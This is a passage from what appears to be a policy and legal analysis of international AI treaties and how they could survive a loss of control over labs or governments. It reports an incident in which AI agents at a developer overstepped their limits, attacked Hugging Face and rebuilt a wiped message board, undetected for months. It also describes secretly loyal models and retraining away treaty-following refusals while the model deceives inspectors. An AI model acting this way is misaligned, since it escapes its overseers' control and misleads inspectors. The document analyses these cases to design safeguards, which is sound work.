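In these incidents, each company had incomplete control of particular systems but still controlled its own organisation, because staff carried out managers' orders. OpenAI could rebuild the service its agents had been using and wipe their message board. But the agents built a new board within days of OpenAI restarting the evaluations, so the company had stopped the behaviour without removing its cause.

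For anyone relying on a developer's promises, the delay is more troubling. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. In June, the company could have made a sincere but incorrect promise that its agents were staying within their limits.

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control is the ability to monitor and stop a system. Institutional control exists when identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's managers had the authority but lacked the information. Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that organisations give control away through one delegation after another. This explains why so many agents were running at once, but it fits the attack on Hugging Face less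 well, because nobody at OpenAI had delegated that.

The UN panel warned that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could control more capable systems. The warning is reasonable, but the incidents are a poor guide to how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use. Many of the agents were being tested on how well they could attack computer systems, where one would most expect such behaviour.

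### States that cannot direct their own training

A government that does not trust private laboratories to control frontier training might take it over. In a fictional scenario from Forethought, an American project in 2030 puts all frontier development under one man, Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and makes every later model secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots loyal to Reeves surround the White House.

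The legal position would be clearer than with a private company. Under Article 7 of the 2001 articles, what Reeves did as head of the project would count as the state's conduct even if he exceeded his authority or disobeyed orders. If he then took over the government, a treaty would still bind the United States, but other states' complaints to Washington would go to him.

A head of state could openly insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI systems follow his orders, and leave it unclear what they should do when an order is illegal. Forethought thinks this might succeed in a crisis, when officials are in a hurry. His signature on a treaty would still be valid consent, for the same reasons that apply to other governments captured from inside.

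Other governments may want to comply with a treaty but be unable to make their own officials enforce it. China's central government made cleaner air a national priority in 2013, but in 2016 officials in the city of Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality monitors to improve the readings. Local officials had reasons to hide pollution, because their careers depended partly on economic growth and they could get into trouble for bad figures. Beijing had to send its own inspectors around the provinces.

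A city that depends on a frontier laboratory for jobs and prestige could protect it in much the same way, by delaying inspections or warning its managers. This could happen in any country where local governments compete for such companies. The national government would still control its army and borders, but it might not know what was happening in one data centre.

### Is an AI agent's act an act of the state?

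Lawyers disagree about whether a state is responsible when its AI agent breaks into another country's network without instructions to do so. The International Law Commission's commentary says an act of a state "must involve some action or omission by a human being or group". Some lawyers conclude that an autonomous agent cannot act for a state under current law. If they are right, nobody may be responsible for the break-in itself, because the agent is not a legal person and so cannot be held responsible either.

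*Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal for agents that would refuse orders violating a chosen treaty, takes the opposite view, emphasising the word "some" in the commentary. A person usually deploys an agent and tells it what to achieve, so there is normally some human action even if the agent chooses the remaining steps.

There are several possible legal grounds for attributing an AI agent's conduct to a state. The agent might count as an organ of the state in practice, because it depends completely on computing resources that the state provides. It might also act on the state's instructions or under its effective control, or the state might adopt its conduct afterwards. None of these grounds requires the agent to be a legal person. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that giving agents international personality would be counterproductive, because it would separate them from the state that the treaty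 is meant to bind.

The choice of legal ground for attributing an AI agent's conduct to a state matters most when the agent disobeys. A state is responsible for its organs even when they disobey orders. But a state is generally not responsible when a private group carries out its lawful instructions unlawfully, unless the state had effective control over the operation. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that a state would have effective control over its AI agents because it could cut off their computing power at any time, whereas it can only threaten to stop supporting a militia. The events at OpenAI weaken this argument, because the company could have stopped its agents but for about two months its staff did not understand what they needed to stop.

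It may be simpler to treat the agent as equipment. If a navy's torpedo turns the wrong way and sinks a neutral ship, whether the state broke the law depends on what the law required of the crew that fired it, not on whether the torpedo was an organ of the state. This reasoning covers most agents that a government would deploy today, but it becomes less convincing as agents make more decisions after the last human instruction.

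These arguments would make the United States responsible for the attack on Hugging Face only if OpenAI had been acting for the government, but OpenAI ran the evaluations for its own purposes. After a similar attack on a foreign organisation, the American government would normally be in breach only if it had failed in its own duty of due diligence. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that most states that have taken a position accept that this duty covers harm done online.

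### How far do laboratories resemble weak states?

The leaders of an AI laboratory, like the ministers of a weak state, can lose control but keep their titles. Outsiders may then struggle to tell whether either group is unwilling or unable to comply.

Most laboratories are much better organised than a weak state. Their staff normally follow instructions, and their managers know where their computers are. After OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, its leadership was settled again within a week, while Somalia went without a functioning central government for years. When control of a laboratory does fail, the usual threat is that people will leave, whereas a weak state may face an armed rival that holds part of the country.

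A laboratory is also subject to a government. If someone seized the laboratory by force, the police could arrest him and a court could restore the lawful board. Nobody had that power over Somalia's factions. But the government may itself be trying to capture the laboratory, as Anthropic feared in February 2026.

States have more legal continuity than AI developers. No one can buy Somalia or hire away its population, and its obligations will still bind the next government. A company can go bankrupt, or its staff can move to a competitor, leaving its promises binding only on a shell company.

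Loss of control over a laboratory may also be much harder to detect than a civil war. Foreign governments knew that Somalia was at war, but they could not have known in June 2026 what OpenAI's agents were doing, because OpenAI itself did not understand it. Rebels also usually have a commander who can sign a ceasefire, whereas nobody could negotiate with OpenAI on behalf of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face.

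The comparison between AI developers and states with unstable control is closest when a frontier laboratory operates inside a weak state. If rebels seized the province with the data centre, they would control the building but need engineers to run it, and the engineers might leave or sabotage the work. The government's promises would then be worth little, and the rebels' promises would be worth little more until they knew whether the engineers would stay.

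## Who should sign an AI agreement, and how can it survive a loss of control?

States should be the parties to an AI agreement because they can make treaties and send inspectors or police into a data centre. Frontier developers, who run the training, should accept matching duties by contract. Both commitments lose much of their value if someone else takes over the laboratory, so the agreement also needs mechanisms that keep working when the people who signed it can no longer give orders.

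Some researchers would rely on states alone. Others would leave most of the work to private bodies that can operate in several countries.

### A treaty between states alone

One detailed plan for a states-only treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs when it trains a model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need its approval. The cap is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about four times as much computing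 to train. People could keep using existing models.

The coalition would enforce the cap by requiring any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. This limit fits the cap well. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, so sixteen would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or about four years at a more realistic half speed. But they could finish a run of 10²² FLOP in a week or two, so the chip rule does little to enforce the lower threshold.

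Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the two governments to lead and to bring in almost every other country, with sanctions if necessary.

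The best argument for having states sign is that they have powers no company has. They can ban a training run, control chip exports and arrest people who disobey. Their obligations are also more durable than a company's.

A state may sign an agreement but be unable to make its laboratories obey it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require each state to "prohibit and prevent" forbidden development within its borders. A state that discovered a training run above the treaty's compute cap would have to report it to a new international agency and halt it. If the laboratory ignored the government, the state could still report the run but could not halt it.

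It is unclear whether a weak government that promised to "prevent" forbidden AI models, but failed despite reasonable efforts, would be in breach. "Prevent" sounds like a promise of success, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice read the duty to prevent genocide as one of due diligence, which requires states to make reasonable efforts but not to succeed. If judges read an AI treaty the same way, the government's neighbours could face a forbidden model with no claim against anyone. Negotiators should specify whether the treaty requires success or due diligence.

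The two drafts also differ on who would run the treaty. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of only the United States and China, which could act quickly. But if someone captured one of those governments, the other member couldn't outvote it. The draft from If Anyone Builds It proposes a fifteen-seat council that would decide most matters by majority, so it would cope better with one captured member.

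### A treaty with linked developer agreements

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that each government regulate its own frontier developers and that an international agency check whether it does so properly. Under a separate treaty, only states that passed those checks could import the most advanced chips. Governments could also stop a developer that broke the rules from accumulating enough chips for a large training run.

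In that scheme, developers obey domestic law and sign no international agreement. Under a linked developer agreement, each developer would also sign a contract with the international agency on terms set by the treaty. INTELSAT and seabed sponsorship show that companies can take on such duties if states arrange it, but no AI developer has done so.

An agreement that includes both developers and states gives duties to the people who make decisions about training and to the governments that can force them to comply. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a few private companies decide which frontier models to build, how fast to build them, what safeguards to use and when to release them. States keep power over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. Neither a treaty among states alone nor an industry agreement would include both groups.

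The number of contracts would be manageable. Belfield thought international rules could focus on the five to ten largest companies. He also noted that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three suppliers, fewer than for any of the nuclear goods that exporting states control. The threat of losing chips could therefore be powerful, but it works slowly against a captor who already has a data centre full of them.

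A treaty could also give an international body power over developers without asking them to sign. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed a treaty under which a network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if audits found unacceptable risks. Somebody in each country would still have to enforce the pause. Supporters of a treaty are also far from agreeing on its content. The computing thresholds compared in the same paper ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

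### Private governance across borders

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies do most of the work of overseeing AI developers. A government commission would license several of these bodies, and each developer could choose one to certify it. The certifier would publish safety and security standards and audit the developer about once a year. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certifier could withdraw this protection, and the government could withdraw the certifier's licence.

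Private certifiers may hire experts and adopt new technology faster than governments. Developers may also be more willing to show commercial secrets to a neutral body than to a regulator that could use them in another case. Ball added that private bodies work across borders more easily than governments. One certifier could, for instance, inspect a developer's data centres in four countries under a single contract. Ball concluded that private governance was the approach most likely to lead to international collaboration in the long run.

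He offered little evidence for the international part of his argument, a brief aside in a proposal for American law. The Bangladesh factory accord gives that part some support, because private inspectors enforced one set of standards on brands from many countries. But the host state still decided whether the inspectors' office could stay open.

Private governance is the weakest choice if someone seizes control of the developer. Joining is voluntary, so they can give up the certificate and start the forbidden training run. Protection from lawsuits gives them little reason to stay if they expect to control the courts. Private auditors would be more useful as inspectors under a linked agreement, which the developer could not leave as easily.

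### The case against AI safety treaties

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argued that the United States should talk to other countries about AI safety but accept no binding limits. In their view, states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and authoritarian states would use a treaty to catch up with the United States. They also doubted that anyone could check compliance, because inspectors would need access to models, data and code that companies and governments guard closely, and because training was becoming affordable for more countries.

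They also pointed out that people cannot agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, even within one country. This is a good objection to a treaty on the values that models should have, but it is much weaker against a cap on computing power, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without deciding which model outputs are fair.

The Soviet Union destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under the 1987 treaty and let American inspectors watch, so the claim that such agreements will "never bind illiberal nations" is too strong. The prediction about access is harder to dismiss, because an AI treaty would affect private companies' most valuable secrets as well as military equipment.

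Ball raised a related objection to relying on chips. He argued that American export controls had encouraged China to build its own chip industry, and that once China succeeded, the United States could no longer use chips to influence it. His evidence doesn't show that this success is inevitable, as he claimed, but a treaty that depends on a few chip suppliers would weaken as more suppliers appeared.

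The two camps disagree mainly about the danger. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead under their treaty, and think this worthwhile because many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. McBride and Thierer consider several of the feared harms exaggerated, so they think the United States would give up a lot for a small benefit. A treaty that both parties could later leave might set the United States back less than McBride and Thierer fear, but only if its developers could resume work quickly.

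### Devices that can outlast the signatories

Whoever signs it, an AI agreement needs some protection against a loss of control. The protections below have different strengths, and states or companies already use most of them outside AI.

| Device | In use or proposed? | What it can survive | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification of chips and training | Intelligence work is in use. Most technical methods are proposals | Any loss of control, as an alarm | Hidden chips, or nobody able to respond |
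| Acts completed before payment | In use in disarmament, proposed for AI | Any loss of control after the act | New chips |
| Deposits held by a third party | In use in trade and claims, proposed for AI | A change of mind, while the deposit still matters to the person in charge | A captor who does not care about the deposit |
| Shared custody of chips | Used for nuclear weapons, proposed for AI | Capture of one key-holder | Broken locks, or other chips |
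| Successor and change-of-control clauses | In use in commercial contracts | A sale, a merger or an open takeover | Secret capture |
| Third-party guarantees | In use in finance and security treaties | A signatory that cannot pay or perform | A guarantor that backs out |

#### Verification of chips and training

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a developer used its declared chips as it claimed, and that nobody has large numbers of undeclared chips. The paper describes six methods for doing this. Three rely on technology: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like electricity use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

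For example, inspectors could repeat parts of the declared work on chips they trusted and compare the results. They could then estimate how much electricity all the declared work should have used. If the sensors showed that the data centre had used much more, it was probably also running undeclared work.

Baker and colleagues thought each method could eventually verify compliance on its own. The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but a determined state could probably evade the technical methods until engineers had made substantial progress. The methods also don't fully cover the proposed cap, because the researchers concentrated on uses of thousands of chips for several months, whereas about 780 H100s running at half speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in one month.

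A power meter records a forbidden run no matter who ordered it, so it can still work after a secret capture. Whistleblowers and interviews are less reliable then, because they depend on how many accomplices the captor has and how loyal they are. A captor who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI systems would have few people left who might report him. He could also shut out the inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggested that other states could treat this as a violation in itself, but someone would still have to stop the run.

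#### Acts completed before payment

A government that expects to lose control can carry out part of its promise while it still can. Ukraine gave up its warheads this way, receiving reactor fuel as they left. A government that feared a coup could let foreign engineers remove a quarter of its chips, receive a payment, and then hand over the next quarter. If the coup came halfway through, the new rulers would have only half the chips.

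The new rulers could still buy more chips, so removal needs export controls to go with it.

#### Deposits held by a third party

Iran made a deposit of this kind under the 1981 agreement that ended the Tehran hostage crisis. Part of its frozen money went into an account at a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank. The account paid American claimants who won their cases against Iran, and Iran had to refill it whenever it fell below $500 million. By the time Iran stopped refilling it in the 1990s, the account had paid many of the claims.

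Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, considered a similar arrangement for AI, in which the United States would deposit money or other assets and forfeit them if it broke a commitment. Deciding when to return the deposit is hard, because if the United States got it back on a fixed date, it could break the commitment the next day.

When control is unstable, a deposit that is returned late must also be much larger to deter cheating. The government in the earlier calculation could gain 5 by cheating, would lose future benefits worth only 1.7 to it, and had a 30 percent chance of losing power each year. A deposit would have to make up the difference of 3.3. If the government could recover the deposit after one year, about 5.2 would be enough to stop it cheating. If it had to wait ten years, the deposit would need to be about 335, because its leaders would have only a 3 percent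 chance of still being in office.

Patell and Guest suggested avoiding the problem by keeping AI chips in a foreign country over which the United States had little influence. Americans could use the chips remotely every day, so nobody would need to return them, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke the agreement. A powerful enough country might take the chips back by force if it acted before the host destroyed them.

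The deposit must also belong to someone whose losses would matter to the person in control. A security chief who has captured a private laboratory may not care that the government loses its money, but he would care more about losing chips the laboratory needs.

#### Shared custody of chips

Between 1959 and 1963, launching the American Thor missiles based in Britain required a British officer and an American officer each to turn a key. A similar arrangement for AI would use chips that run large training jobs only with digital approval from several parties. Nobody has yet built such a chip that a hostile owner could not tamper with. Hosting chips abroad is a partial substitute because the host can cut their power, but the host could also use them without the other parties' approval.

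It matters whether the parties must agree to start a run or to stop one. Baker and colleagues suggested requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, to prevent abuse. That protects honest developers, but it could also let a captured government block a shutdown of its own laboratory. If a run can continue only while several parties approve it, one honest party can stop it by withdrawing approval.

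Adding key-holders can make the system safer without making it unusable. Suppose a captor has an independent 5 percent chance of taking over each key-holder. If there are two key-holders and a run needs approval from both, the captor has a 0.25 percent chance of controlling both. But if each key-holder also has a 5 percent chance of collapsing, there is a nearly 10 percent chance that nobody can approve lawful work. With three key-holders, any two of whom can approve a run, both risks are about 0.7 percent. The calculation fails if one captor can easily control two key-holders, so the key-holders should not depend on the same government or supplier.

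#### Successor and change-of-control clauses

Commercial contracts often bind whoever takes over a company's business, and many loans let the lender demand early repayment if the borrower gets a new owner. Investment funds use "key-person" clauses, which stop new investments when named managers leave. An agreement with an AI developer could combine these terms. If the company changed hands or lost most of its senior engineers, it would have to pause large training runs until the agency had checked that the new people were able and willing to comply with the limit.

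The clause should cover anyone who gains the power to direct training, because someone could seize control of a developer without buying shares. That person is unlikely to report the seizure, however, so the clause works mainly against changes of control made openly.

A treaty binds the next government too, but it could also require new inspections after a change of government. The trigger should be something inspectors can observe, such as losing access to a data centre for a day, because governments can avoid deciding whether a coup has happened. American law cuts most aid to a government after a military coup against an elected leader. When Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in 2013, the Obama administration avoided the automatic cut by declining to decide whether there had been a coup.

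#### Third-party guarantees

A bank can promise to pay a fixed sum if a developer breaks its agreement, even if the developer's new managers refuse to pay. Another state can promise to help enforce the agreed limit if a signatory government loses control. Either guarantee can cover a signatory that wants to comply but cannot.

Guarantors can also fail. In 1925 Britain and Italy guaranteed a treaty that barred German troops from the Rhineland, but neither used force when Germany sent troops there in 1936. A guarantee is safer if the guarantor has already committed the money or equipment, because it then has less to decide in a crisis, though a bank's payment still cannot undo a forbidden training run.

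### Can an AI agent refuse to break a treaty?

The measures described so far are meant to stop people from ordering a forbidden run. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that would refuse the order. Such an agent would normally obey the state that deployed it, but would not take any action that breached a treaty its designers had named in advance.

Suppose a government uses one of these agents to allocate work in a state data centre, and an official requests a run three times the cap. The agent checks the request against the treaty and refuses. It would also refuse the same request from a general who had just taken over the ministry. If other governments trusted the agent, they would have less need to watch every order.

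The proposal covers agents that states deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later work. It has some technical basis, because developers already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI has marketed a military model as trained on material that includes the law of war. But users can still get many models to do what their developers meant them to refuse. An agent might also misread the treaty or find a loophole.

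A captor who can retrain the agent can get around it more simply by copying the model files, training the copy on examples in which it carries out forbidden orders, and replacing the original with the copy. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to those files can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse. This would probably take far less computing than the cap on training runs allows, so the cap would not prevent it. The altered agent could still quote the treaty correctly when inspectors questioned it.

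Treaty-following AI could therefore survive a change of minister, or a coup by people who held office but lacked the AI's files or the engineers. If whoever seized control had both the files and the engineers, it could survive only if inspectors checked that the agent in use was identical to the one they had approved, or if several parties shared custody of its files.

Even this would not stop the captor from building a different agent. Patell and Guest considered designing models to refuse to help build successors that lack the same limits. They thought this would be extremely difficult, and that success would be dangerous because people might be unable to correct a badly chosen principle.

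### How could the United States promise restraint?

Patell and Guest were mainly concerned with a government that might become too strong. If China or Russia believed that AI would soon let the United States threaten their survival, they might attack before that happened. Patell and Guest asked how the United States could convince them that it would not use such an advantage. This is Fearon's problem of the rising state, with AI as the source of the state's power.

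Making an AI agreement last is hard because a penalty that looks severe today might be trivial to a country that later became overwhelmingly powerful. The country's leaders or their aims might also change, as happened before the United States left the Iran nuclear deal.

The model shows which penalties could help. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by using its advantage. If it would lose 30 in reputation by breaking its promise, it would still come out 70 ahead, so the penalty must be at least 100. Spending 30 in advance to show good faith would not help either, because the money would be gone whatever the government did later, and using the advantage would still gain it 100. An aggressive government would spend the 30 if that persuaded its rivals not to attack in the meantime.

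Patell and Guest described several measures that need no new technology. The United States could:

- hold regular talks with its rivals about how it would use AI
- appoint officials with a record of restraint
- write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its models should behave
- give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes and covert action
- require the president to consult Congress before a first strike

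They thought each measure was probably too weak alone, but that several together might reassure a rival. Measures written into law should last longest, because a new president can replace officials much more easily than he can get a law repealed. Even so, presidents have found ways around limits on their war powers. In 2011, the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were not the kind of "hostilities" that needed approval from Congress after sixty days.

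Stronger measures would need technology that does not yet exist in a reliable form. Weapons might have built-in checks that let them fire only after an enemy attack. Separate systems might lock or destroy important American assets if the United States struck first. An enemy could try to trigger those separate systems with false evidence, and the United States could build new weapons without either restriction.

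The Iran deal contained a less drastic automatic penalty. Any participant could complain to the UN Security Council of serious non-compliance, and UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so states friendly to Iran could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China disputed that this was valid, which matters because even an automatic penalty needs other states to apply it.

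Patell and Guest concluded that the United States would struggle to promise restraint credibly if rivals were sure that it would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it. Making a credible promise would be easier if rivals were unsure, since modest reassurance might be enough to stop them from attacking. This is plausible, but it means the promise may become less convincing as AI improves.

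### When a captor takes over a developer that has signed

Suppose the government and the laboratory both sign the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. On 1 March the laboratory's head of security secretly takes control. He replaces the people who could stop him, and the chief executive signs whatever he approves. On 10 March he starts a large training run on 8,000 H100s. At half their peak speed, the run passes the limit in just under three days. If it continues for a month, it will use about ten times the limit.

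| | Bare pledge | States-only treaty | Linked agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Perhaps a leak | Power meters and inspectors | The same, plus staff who can report to the agency |
| Notice | Nobody has to give it | The government must report the run once it finds out | The laboratory must report the takeover, and inspectors must report the run |
| Suspension | Other signatories can abandon their own pledges | The government must halt the run, if it can | The chips stop when inspectors withhold approval |
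| Liability | None under the pledge | The state, if it failed in its duty | The laboratory and its guarantor, and the state for its own failures |

Under the pledge, outsiders may not learn of the run until the captor uses the new model. The government might prosecute him for fraud or another crime, but it would do so under its own law.

The states-only treaty is much better at detection if inspectors are already in the building. If they notice the extra electricity use on 11 March and tell the government, it has two days to get a court order and send the police before the run passes the cap. If the captor's guards keep the police out, the government may be able to cut the power from outside. The other states could suspend their own obligations after a serious breach, but this would not stop the run and might restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent.

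Because the captor is a private person, the state would be liable only if it had broken its own promise. If the state had promised to make reasonable efforts and sent the police at once, it might owe nothing. The laboratory would owe the other states nothing in either case.

Under the linked agreement in this example, the chips need fresh approval every day from foreign inspectors, who check the meters first. The laboratory has accepted responsibility for any run on its machines, whoever ordered it. On 11 March the inspectors see work they cannot explain and withhold approval. The chips stop after about a third of the permitted computing, without anyone having to discover the capture or prove who is in charge.

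This agreement is more disruptive for an honest laboratory, because a faulty meter could stop lawful work. A longer interval between approvals would cause fewer interruptions, but three days would be enough for the captor to exceed the cap. He might also break the locks on the chips, and then the linked agreement would have to rely on the police too.

The international agency could claim the laboratory's deposit and seek more money from its guarantor. The captor might lose little, while shareholders who had no part in his plan might bear most of the loss. But the money could compensate people the model harmed, and the risk of losing it would give the owners a reason to guard against capture.

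If the captor also controlled the government, he would receive the inspectors' complaint himself under the states-only treaty and could order the police to stay away. The linked agreement would still have some effect if other countries held the deposit and the keys to the chips. If he broke the locks, they could refuse him new chips and impose sanctions, but they could stop the run only by sabotage or force.
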